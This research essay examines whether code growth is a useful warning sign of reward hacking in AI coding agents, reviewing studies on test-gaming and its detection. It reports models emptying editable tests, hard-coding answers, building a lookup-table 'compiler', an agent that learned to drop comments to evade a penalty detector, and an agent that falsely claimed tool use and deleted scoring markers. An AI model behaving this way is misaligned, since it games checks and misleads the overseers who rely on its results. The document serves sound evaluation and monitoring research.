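For the first version of the labels, Jiang and colleagues sent an attempt to the judge only if it passed the visible tests or changed them, and only if the solution was at least 20 characters long. The length requirement could exclude very short cheating programs.

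A check of 1,000 skipped attempts with editable tests found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution. Of all 4,292 attempts of this type, 95.5% were judged to be shortcuts. The length filter had also skipped 84 attempts that passed read-only tests with a single print statement, such as `print(7)`, which is only eight characters long.

Judging the skipped attempts added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset, about a quarter of the final total. The filter had skipped roughly half of these because the solution was too short. Nearly all the others were failed attempts at hard-coding, which it had skipped because they didn't pass the visible tests.

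The omission also affected detectors trained on the first labels, which counted the emptied-test attempts as honest. Two of these detectors, which used the model's internal activity, ranked those attempts as less likely to be gamed than honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20.

### The detector that the model learned to evade

Jiang and colleagues also used detectors to penalise cheating during reinforcement learning, with read-only tests and a prompt that allowed hard-coding. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing, minus ten times the detector's score. A passing shortcut that the detector scores at 0.9 gets a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, while one scored at 0.02 gets 0.8. This gives the model a strong incentive either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways that the detector doesn't recognise.

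One detector used only the words and word pairs in the files. It worked well at first, largely because the model tended to name the shortcut in a comment. It did so in 93% of the cheating solutions in the original read-only test data.

During training, the model stopped writing most of those comments but kept cheating. The detector's AUC on passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. Over the second half of training, 46% of passing programs cheated. Most of these shortcuts came from a few training runs, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

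Removing comments leaves the memorised answers in place, and the seven-feature solution detector had an AUC of 0.96 when run on the same shortcuts afterwards. The main monitor, which reads the model's internal activity while it writes, also remained much more effective when used as a penalty. Strong penalties based on it reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing programs to 1–5%.

Deleting comments to evade detection also makes a file shorter, so an alarm based on total line count would have become less likely to flag these programs as the model got better at hiding them.

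In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on problems with only one visible test and subtracted 0.003 from the reward for every 100 characters of code. Without a penalty for cheating, seven of ten runs ended in reward hacking. In those seven, the model passed the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on fewer than 2%. Hard-coding the answer to a single test usually takes less code than solving the problem, so a length penalty does not discourage it.

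### Larger tasks are not the same as growing programs

The best evidence for a link between size and gaming comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents were asked to build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might do both in one query.

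They measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gap was often wider on larger tasks. They measured task size by the length of a reference implementation, a complete program that passes both sets of tests. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in that length.

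The kernel's reference has about 110,000 lines, 73 times the JSON parser's roughly 1,500. On this trend, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel (27 × log₁₀ 73). But the fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so task size is a poor guide to what happens in a particular run.

This result describes differences between tasks rather than growth during revision. The length of the reference is fixed before the agent starts, so it is the same for every revision of every program written for that task, whether honest or gamed. Comparing a parser with a kernel therefore can't show whether gamed versions of one program are longer than honest ones.

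One run on the C compiler task gives a direct comparison. The reference compiler has about 50,000 lines, and the agent produced these two programs:

| | Genuine compiler | Lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | 7,900 | 2,900 |
| Visible tests passed | 53% | 97% |
| Held-out tests passed | 43% | 0% |
| Gap | 10 points | 97 points |

To make the lookup table, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs. Its own "compiler" computes a hash of the input text, uses it to look up the saved output, and writes a program that prints that output. It can't compile any other program. The search procedure chose it over the genuine compiler from earlier in the same run because it passed more visible tests.

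The gamed program was 63% shorter, so an alarm triggered by code growth would have missed the clearest exploit that Zhao and colleagues describe. The program had about 63 lines for each of the task's 46 visible tests. At that rate, its table would be as long as the 7,900-line compiler at about 125 tests and as long as the reference at about 790.

Adding visible tests would make such a table longer, but it doesn't reliably stop the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

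### Why larger tasks have wider gaps

Test coverage may explain much of the trend. The tasks with references under 10,000 lines average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test per 96 lines. Those with references over 25,000 lines average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one per 844 lines. Larger systems also have many more ways for features to interact, since 10 features make 45 pairs and 40 make 780.

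Most of the failures weren't deliberate exploits. In one case, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature. The code passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the pieces couldn't share information about tables. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't deliberate reward hacking, although their measure still counts the whole 65-point gap.

A much larger program, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, had a smaller gap. On a different set of tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points.

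The compiler's main weakness was that it accepted invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. It lacked the checks needed to reject them, and adding those checks would make the code longer.

### Memorised answers that didn't pay off

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems and based the reward on the share of tests passed. They then inspected 700 programs by hand, four for each of 175 problems, and found shortcuts in 60. Of these, 56 hard-coded example inputs and outputs, and four gave a constant or trivial answer.

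Fifty-nine of the 60 failed the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so its hard-coded examples were unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure program length, but the one harmless program must have been longer than it needed to be. A program that only prints a constant or a few memorised answers is usually shorter than a real contest solution. If the other programs were also shorter, a search for surplus code would have found the harmless one and missed most of the failures.

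Jiang and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In 150 of their read-only attempts, the program contained a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs had code that solved the problem, plus extra branches for the visible inputs. This kind of shortcut fits premise 4 best, because the branches add unnecessary length, but it does the least damage.

### Two cases from self-improving systems

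*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and researchers score the results on programming benchmarks. Some agents falsely claimed to have used tools, for example to run tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts by looking for special markers in the record of tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring relied on.

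Reviewers can detect the removal of a marker by looking for changes to code that the score depends on. Looking for growth doesn't help here, because the removal takes a deletion or a small edit.

The best agent from *Darwin Godel Machine*, by contrast, grew through useful changes. One change lengthened its main file from 203 lines to 276. It made the agent retry when it had produced no changes or had changed only test files, which makes one kind of cheating harder. Another lengthened its file-editing tool from 155 lines to 212 so that the agent could view part of a file. With their new tests, the two changes added 261 lines. An alarm for code growth would have been more likely to flag this agent than the one that removed the markers.

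The second case involves CUDA kernels, small routines that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels. After outside users questioned some of the reported speeds, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

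A kernel that doesn't have to compute the right answer can leave out part of the calculation, which makes it faster and shorter. Its size would probably not have revealed the problem, and the shorter code might have looked elegant. Running the kernel separately and comparing its output with a trusted answer would be a much better check.

An earlier study, included in *SpecBench*, suggests that misleading gains are common in this kind of work. Agents optimised 43 kernels for 100 steps, using a public score that measured the speed of each kernel in isolation. The researchers then measured whether the new kernels sped up the training of complete models. Across all agent versions tested, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the public score without speeding up this training.

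That figure overstates cheating, because a kernel can be faster without measurably speeding up a training run that spends most of its time elsewhere. Still, the study lists some clear exploits, such as turning off calculations that training needs, handling only a narrow range of input shapes, or changing a global precision setting. The first two can make a kernel shorter, and the third may take one line. The gap between public and real success more than doubled between steps 10 and 100, from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. The study didn't report how the kernels' lengths changed over those steps, which is the comparison premise 4 needs.

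### Overfitting without growth

In the contest searches that Pelleriti and colleagues traced, some winning programs overfitted the public tests, although programs typically didn't grow. Selection alone can produce overfitting, even without a shortcut.

Suppose a search generates 100 equally good programs, and chance differences between the public test cases give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will be about 25 points above the average, but that advantage will disappear on new test cases. The winning program has overfitted the public tests, although no cheating was involved.

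Adjusting a setting from 0.90 to 0.87 because it works better on the public cases is a normal way to improve a program, even if the gain doesn't carry over to the private cases. Adding a branch that recognises one public case and returns a stored answer is reward hacking. Both changes can produce the same gap between public and private scores, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart. Line count doesn't help much, since the new setting adds no lines and the branch might add two.

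## Hidden behaviour and the difficulty of checking large programs

Premise 4 also covers hidden behaviour. It could mean that a program that has grown a lot is more likely to contain deliberately concealed behaviour, or that growth makes any unobserved behaviour harder to find, including behaviour that a model introduced by accident. The case for the first reading is weak. There is much better evidence that large programs are harder to check, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

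### Why growth is poor evidence of concealment

A hidden behaviour can consist of one condition and one action, like the two lines added to the digit function earlier.

Honest revision usually adds far more code than a small hidden behaviour or test-gaming shortcut does. Adding two lines gives a growth ratio of 1.33 in a six-line function and 1.002 in a 1,000-line program. An alarm based on this ratio is therefore least sensitive in large programs, which are also the hardest to read.

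### Why more code is harder to check

The number of possible routes through a program can grow much faster than the program. Ten `if` statements in a row allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of outcomes, and twenty allow up to 2²⁰, which is more than a million. Cyclomatic complexity rises only from 11 to 21 because it counts only independent paths.

People also review large changes less well. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. It also cites one programmer who put the limit for a good review at about 50 changed lines. But *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that very small changes can be hard to review too, because they may not show enough of the surrounding program. So splitting a large revision into many small ones may not solve the problem.

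AI reviewers have similar trouble. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of using models to dismiss false bug warnings at Tencent. Where every method failed, the function with the warning was on average 95.6 lines longer than in the dataset as a whole. Longer functions may also contain harder problems, so length may not be the only cause. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) gives a more specific reason: models often misread the order in which code runs when its control structures are complex.

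Repairs also become less reliable as programs grow. In *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), repeated rounds of finding and fixing vulnerabilities helped most when the model worked on a single file. On whole projects, the model often used later rounds to deal with the side effects of earlier repairs.

### Why no tool can always identify inert code

Code growth is a problem for reviewers partly because no tool can remove all the inert code from every program. Rice's theorem, from 1951, covers questions about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

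This function shows why the theorem applies to inert code:

```python
def answer():
    search()
    return 30
```

Suppose `search` is a long calculation with no output of its own. If it finishes, the function returns 30, and deleting the last line would change the result. If it runs forever, Python never reaches the last line, so that line is inert. A tool that could always tell whether such a line is inert could also tell whether any calculation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

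The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A simple analysis can prove that an unused variable has no effect, and a computer can test the digit function on all 100,000 numbers in the puzzle's range. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical for much larger ranges, though. A function that accepts any 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years.

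In practice, tool designers have to choose which mistakes to risk. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that remove features a user doesn't need. Two people cut down 11 programs by hand, keeping the wanted feature and its error handling, and the researchers compared the tools' results with these versions.

Debloating tools that ran tests to decide what to keep removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed, including error handling and the code that stops parallel threads from interfering with each other. Tools that analysed the code without running tests often kept unneeded functions. An earlier comparison, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), found that 36.6% of the reduced programs couldn't perform the functions they were supposed to keep.

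Removing whole features is more ambitious than removing inert code, but a tool that relies on tests can make the same mistake in both, treating code as useless because the tests pass without it.

### Coverage and deletion tests

Coverage tools record which code runs during testing, so they help find code that the tests never reach. But code can run during testing without any test checking what it does.

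In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues measured how often tests still pass when the code in a method they run is removed. They emptied 28,808 methods in 21 open-source Java projects, one at a time. If a method had to return a value, they made it return fixed values such as 0 and 1. For 2,540 methods, or 9%, no test failed after any of these changes. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

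One of these methods checked that a calculation had at least two arguments and raised an error otherwise. Six tests ran the method, but all of them supplied enough arguments, so the check had no effect on those tests. It would still have raised an error for a user who supplied only one argument.

Another method compared words by sound, and its only test never checked the answers. When the researchers added the check, they found that one of the test's examples was wrong.

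A deletion test can therefore find code that the tests don't check, but it can't show that the code is useless. It also flags more code than developers want to follow up. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 of these methods with developers, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests.

### Comparing two versions on many inputs

Differential fuzzing doesn't need a test suite. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the old and new versions on each, and compares their outputs.

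Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to check whether models preserve behaviour. They asked six models to make Python programs either faster or simpler, and to return the original if they couldn't do so safely. The programs came from three collections of coding problems. They excluded refactorings that timed out or failed to compile, which left 3,538. They ran 2,000 inputs on each single function and 1,000 on each complete program, and counted any mismatch as a change in behaviour.

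Between 19% and 35% of each model's refactorings changed behaviour. GPT-4o did best and Codestral, an open-weight model from Mistral, did worst. The existing tests missed about a fifth of the changes:

| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings that changed behaviour | Share of these that passed every test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 22.1% | 20.7% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 25.3% | 21.6% |
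| APPS | 21.2 | 32.1% | 22.4% |

APPS has about seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly repeat the same paths through the code.

In total, 202 refactorings changed behaviour and still passed all the tests, though no one had asked the models to hide anything. If every refactoring that preserved behaviour also passed, about one in 14 of the passing refactorings had changed behaviour.

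When models were asked to simplify code, they changed its behaviour roughly 26% of the time, about as often as when they were asked to make it faster, so asking for less code doesn't make a revision safe. These rates come from older models, and current ones may do better. The study didn't report whether longer refactorings changed behaviour more often.

Fuzzing also has limits. If the versions agree on 2,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 0.15% of all inputs, since 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For the digit puzzle, that still allows wrong answers for up to 150 numbers.

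Real fuzzers can improve on random choice by favouring inputs that run new parts of the code. Dristi and Dwyer's *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that automates the comparison, does this. When tested on pairs of programs written separately for the same task, it detected 92% of the pairs that behaved differently, while three language models acting as judges detected 82%, 75% and 51%. The models detected nearly all the differences when one program was a copy of the other with a single edit. This suggests that extensive rewriting makes a change in behaviour harder for a model to detect.

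The tool compares only printed output and returned values, not effects such as writing to a file. It would miss MITRE's example of a line that emails credit card numbers, unless the line also changed the program's normal output. Comparing versions also can't find a fault that was already in the first version. In an extension task, many differences are intentional, so someone still has to decide which are mistakes.

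### Security after ten rounds of revision

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs in which automatic tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four prompt styles, with no human corrections between rounds, producing 400 versions.

The researchers report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of revision. They don't state the baseline, which can't be the original programs because those had none. Versions from the first rounds averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity, compared with 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

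The prompt made a large difference:

| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Improve it (no details) | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Requests for better security made the code safer in 27% of rounds, mostly early ones, but later rounds often cancelled out the gains. The programs also started with no known vulnerabilities, so the number could only stay at zero or rise.

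The correlation between increases in complexity and the number of vulnerabilities was 0.64. Vulnerabilities rose by an average of 14.3% for every 10% increase in complexity. If that pattern held as a program grew, doubling its complexity would result in about 2.6 times as many vulnerabilities. This estimate is less certain than it looks because the 400 versions came from only ten programs, and the analysis seems to treat them as independent.

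### How much of this is simply more code?

Longer programs have more places for mistakes, so a correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities may only reflect size. Here is an invented example with 200 pieces of code:

| | Simple code with faults | Complex code with faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small pieces | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Large pieces | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
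| All pieces | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Among pieces of code of similar size, complexity makes no difference to the likelihood of faults. Complex code looks more than twice as likely to have faults overall because size is a confounder, meaning a third factor that makes two others appear related.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, found this pattern in 174 classes (self-contained units of code) from a telecommunications system. One of their measures, the total cyclomatic complexity of a class's methods, had a correlation of 0.88 with lines of code. Before they controlled for size, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. After they controlled for it, the figure was 0.80, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from no effect, and none of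 their other measures predicted faults either.

Shukla and colleagues recorded lines of code, but their regression has no separate term for size. The usual check, according to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, is a partial correlation that removes the effect of the logarithm of line count. For complexity (c), vulnerabilities (v) and size (s), the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_cv − r_cs × r_sv) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_sv²))

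If complexity and size have a correlation of 0.88, as in the telecommunications system, the effect of controlling for size depends on how strongly size correlates with vulnerabilities. If that correlation is 0.5, the reported correlation of 0.64 between complexity and vulnerabilities falls to 0.49, and complexity is still informative. If it is 0.7, the 0.64 falls to 0.07. The published results don't show which is closer to the truth.

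Researchers disagree about whether to control for size. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that size isn't a confounder because it doesn't causally precede the other measures. For example, adding branches to a program also makes it longer. If the extra length leads to mistakes, controlling for size removes part of the real effect of adding branches.

*Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) examined seven measures in 23 systems. Class size consistently explained part of the link between a measure and defects for only one measure, the number of other classes a class depends on. Results for most of the others varied between systems, so El Emam's strong result may not apply everywhere.

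Either way, the 0.64 doesn't show that complexity is a better warning sign than a line count. A rise in vulnerabilities is still a concern even if it comes simply from having more code. If a program triples in length and its vulnerabilities rise from two to six, it has no more vulnerabilities per line, but reviewers have four more to find and three times as much code to read.

### When revision deletes the safeguards

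Later evidence makes growth look like a weaker predictor. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran 96 chains of ten revisions with GPT-4o, using similar styles of prompt. By the end, 43.7% of chains had more vulnerabilities than the original program, according to an automatic scanner. The researchers also measured churn, the number of lines added plus the number deleted:

| Request | Average churn (lines) | Chains with more vulnerabilities | Correlation between churn and degradation |
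| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add features | 79.6 | 52.8% | 0.156 |
| Improve it (no details) | 60.5 | 44.5% | 0.118 |
| Make it faster | 40.6 | 38.2% | 0.089 |
| Make it more secure | 36.4 | 28.6% | 0.072 |

Requests that led to more churn also led to more vulnerabilities. But among chains with the same request, churn explained at most about 2% of the variation in vulnerabilities (0.156² ≈ 0.024). The type of request is therefore more informative about vulnerabilities than the amount of code that changed. Churn also isn't the same as growth. Scored searches deleted and restored lines, which counts as churn but adds no code.

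Some of the damage came from removing safeguards. When asked to simplify one program, the model removed a function that checked users' input. When asked to speed up another, it replaced specific error handling with a block that ignored every error. Neither change triggered the scanner, because scanners detect known patterns of bad code and a missing safeguard may not leave one. The first change also made the program shorter, so an alarm for code growth would not have gone off either. The memory and database programs in Shukla and colleagues' study lost safeguards in a similar way during the first two rounds.

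Chen and colleagues then used GPT-5-Nano to test whether rejecting revisions that failed the scan would help. No chain ended with more serious vulnerabilities that the scanner could detect. But a second model, acting as reviewer, found that other security problems had increased in 20.8% of chains, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. The researchers suggest that passing the scan led GPT-5-Nano to attempt larger changes.

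That explanation is doubtful. The percentages correspond to 20 and 12 chains out of 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the scanner with ordinary tests gave 12.5%, the same as no protection. It is safer to conclude that the scanner didn't prevent these hidden losses.

In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) had five models revise their own new programs three times using feedback from a scanner. The share of programs rated secure rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, mostly in the first round. But the same scanner supplied both the feedback and the final ratings, so the improvement is in a visible score, and no held-out check tested whether the models had removed safeguards.

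Chen and colleagues had more success with a system that lists a program's important safeguards and rejects revisions that remove them. It also runs the tests and the scanner and limits the size of each change. With all these protections, hidden security problems increased in only 2.1% of chains, or about two of the 96.

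## How to test size growth as a warning sign

Code growth would be a useful early warning only if it were greater in bad runs, appeared early, and added information that reviewers' existing checks don't provide. Researchers have tested other signs of reward hacking in these ways, and the same methods would work for code growth.

### What an early warning must do

Pooling runs from different tasks can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether each submission took a shortcut. Its answers had an AUC of 0.922 across all attempts, but only 0.785 among attempts at the same problem. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets, gives a similar warning about pooling data from different sources.

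The runs should also have similar outcomes. On read-only tests, restricting the comparison to attempts that passed the visible tests lowered the AUC for the number of turns from 0.732 to 0.573. It slightly raised the AUC for reply length, from 0.577 to 0.622 (95% interval 0.525 to 0.715), which is the most favourable result for length in the study.

A warning sign is early only relative to some event. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives an example from model training, where a precursor signal crossed a threshold of 0.35 near step 124 on average, about 40 steps before the rate of hacking reached 25%, near step 164. The paper calls the threshold descriptive, though nearby values give the same order of events. A monitor in real use would need its threshold set beforehand.

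Jiang and colleagues also ran their detectors on unfinished replies, such as those 25% or 50% complete. They measured progress as a share of the full reply, not from where the shortcut began, so some detections may have come after the model had begun to cheat.

A shortcut's extra lines appear at the same time as the shortcut, so code growth can give lead time only if something else makes the program longer first, such as a series of failed repairs. Lead time also means little without a false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off for every program at the second version would have a long lead time without showing which programs will take shortcuts.

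Programs often get longer with each round whether or not the agent is reward hacking, so researchers should test how much code growth improves on simple predictors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes this kind of comparison when predicting whether an agent's next action will be a hacking edit. It starts with the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions, then measures how much a signal from the model's internal activity improves the prediction.

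### Four ways to measure growth

Here is an invented history of one program with 20 visible tests. Every revision is honest except the last:

| Version | Change | Total lines | Code lines | Inert code lines | Visible score | Held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First solution | 50 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Explanatory comments | 80 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | Code for a missed case | 100 | 60 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
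| 4 | Checks for malformed input | 115 | 75 | 15 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | Hard-coded answers to the last two visible tests | 119 | 79 | 15 | 100% | 90% |

And here are four growth signals, all measured from version 1:

| Version | Growth ratio, all lines | Growth ratio, code lines | Inert lines added | Code lines added per held-out point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0 | No gain yet |
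| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 15 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 1.98 | 15 | 1.95 |

The raw growth ratio rises most at version 2, where the only change is better documentation, so comments and formatting are the obvious cause of false alarms. Researchers can remove comments and formatting differences by parsing each version and printing it again in a standard layout. In Python, they must delete docstrings separately because the parser treats them as part of the program.

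When comments are excluded, the largest increase comes at version 3, which added 20 lines and fixed a real fault. Size growth gives a false alarm whenever a program gains useful features. Splitting functions also triggers one, as in the Java files that GPT-5.1 refactored.

The inert-code signal doesn't rise at version 3, because deleting the new code would lower the score. It rises sharply at version 4 because none of the tests contains malformed input, so deleting the input checks changes nothing. Defensive code is its main source of false alarms. The signal also misses the shortcut, because deleting the hard-coded answers would make two visible tests fail.

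A better version of this signal would run the deletion test separately on visible and held-out inputs, then count the lines that affect only the visible results. In the example, it would flag exactly the four gamed lines. It should also work on the lookup-table "compiler" from *SpecBench*. It would still falsely flag legitimate code for a rare case that appears only in the visible tests. This version depends on what the lines do and hardly at all on how many there are.

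Dividing growth by the held-out gain is fairer to productive growth, such as the longer mathematics answers that Javaji and colleagues found. In the example, the ratio is reasonable at version 3 but rises at version 4, because input checks don't raise the held-out score. The ratio gives false alarms when code grows for a benefit that the held-out tests don't score, such as speed or safety. A program that passes every held-out test from the start cannot improve its score, so even one extra line makes the ratio infinite.

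A more basic weakness of this signal is that calculating it requires the held-out score, and comparing that score with the visible one indicates the shortcut more directly. The gap between the two scores is zero until version 5 and then jumps to 10 points, whereas all four growth signals rise more at an honest version than at the gamed one.

### Rare cheating and false alarms

Suppose a growth alarm flags 60% of bad runs and 30% of good ones. These rates are invented, and they correspond to an AUC of 0.65. The alarm's precision, meaning the share of flagged runs that are actually bad, depends on how common bad runs are:

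precision = (0.6 × share bad) / (0.6 × share bad + 0.3 × share good)

The table applies this formula to 10,000 runs, using the two shortcut rates that Jiang and colleagues found under neutral prompts:

| | Read-only tests (0.9% bad) | Editable tests (19.5% bad) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad runs | 90 | 1,950 |
| Bad runs flagged | 54 | 1,170 |
| Good runs flagged | 2,973 | 2,415 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 32.6% |

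With read-only tests, reviewers would investigate about 56 runs for every shortcut they found and would still miss 36 of the 90 bad runs.

A flag doubles the odds that a run is bad, because the alarm is twice as likely to flag a bad run as a good one, but very small odds are still small when doubled. If 0.9% of runs are bad, the alarm would have to be about 110 times as likely to flag a bad run as a good one for half the flagged runs to be bad. If it still caught 60% of bad runs, it could flag only about 0.5% of good ones. If 19.5% of runs are bad, it could flag about 15% of good runs and half the flagged runs would still be bad.

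Even the 33% figure probably overstates how well code growth signals cheating. When the tests were editable, cheating was common enough for a weak alarm to be useful, but honest replies were usually longer than cheating ones.

Checking every version makes false alarms more common. If each of ten honest revisions had an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 40% of honest runs would have at least one.

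A weak alarm can still help reviewers decide what to read first. If they had time for 3,027 of the 10,000 runs with read-only tests, they would find 54 shortcuts by reading the flagged runs, compared with about 27 by reading runs chosen at random. That might be worthwhile, since counting lines takes little effort. The unflagged runs would still need other checks.

### Held-out tests and model judges

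*EvilGenie* compares two of the most common checks on the same submissions for 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent gets a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four. The agents are OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous because a test was wrong or the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these, compared with at most 2.1% of the other 145. An agent may therefore cheat because its task is faulty, which is another reason to compare runs of the same task.

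Across the three agents' 462 submissions, the published breakdowns show 14 clear hacks. Seven of these passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test, which is the pattern that held-out tests look for. The others either passed everything or failed the visible tests as well. Seven more submissions showed the same pattern without being clear hacks:

- three used correct algorithms that were too slow
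- one missed an unusual case
- three used heuristics, meaning partial methods that don't solve the problem in general

The honest solutions in this group each failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures would have removed those false alarms, though it might also have missed some hacks.

The researchers also had language models judge each submission by reading the problem and the final code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 made one. Across all problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of the good submissions and missed 2 of 12 hacks. The true miss rate may be higher, because people reviewed few of the submissions that automatic checks had not flagged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, possibly because its tasks were more complex.

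We can put these checks through the same calculation as the growth alarm:

| Check | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Precision if 0.9% are bad | Precision if 19.5% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth alarm (invented rates) | 60% | 30% | 2% | 33% |
| Held-out tests, *EvilGenie* | 50% | 1.6% | 23% | 89% |
| GPT-5 as judge, *EvilGenie* | 83% | 1% | 43% | 95% |
| Detection in METR's study | 83% | 4.6% | 14% | 81% |

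The catch rates for *EvilGenie* are based on 12 or 14 hacks, so they could easily be off by 20 percentage points. They would also change if heuristics counted as hacks, because Claude Code used heuristics on 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. But the low false-alarm rates come from hundreds of submissions, and they account for most of the advantage over the growth alarm.

Model judges do less well on long agent runs. Quan and colleagues tested six models on 5,021 cases, and the best had an AUC of 0.962. But the four strongest judges tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long runs with tools, mainly because they missed more hacks. Those datasets also differ from the rest in task type and labelling, so length may not be the cause. A growth signal would still be most likely to add to what a judge finds on long runs, since the program has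 more room to grow and the judge has more chances to overlook a shortcut.

### Judging runs side by side

A judge may find a hack more easily if it can compare the run with others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 coding conversations, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, which averaged 26 messages, and three software engineers checked them. Judges saw the conversations one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

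The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations. An F1 score combines precision with the share of cases caught. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% in the group setting.

Neither result is impressive, because the benchmark is almost evenly split and random guessing would score about 50%. The judges were mainly too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks. It also gained the most from groups, improving by 34 points. Later judges may do better, as the four strong models in *RH-Detect* classified 76% to 83% of cases correctly on a set that included these conversations, though with a different prompt.

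Judges were also better at naming the type of hack when more of the conversations in the group were honest. The honest share ranged from 25% to 90%. Judges presumably need normal examples to see what is unusual.

A monitor for code growth could use the same idea, flagging a program that has grown much more than others written by the same model for the same task, rather than any program that has doubled in length. If the typical program grows 1.9-fold, 2.0-fold growth is unremarkable. This would remove many of the false alarms caused by verbose models or growing requirements. It would fail if the model cheated in the same way on most runs, because the typical run would then involve cheating too.

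### How much reasoning a shortcut needs

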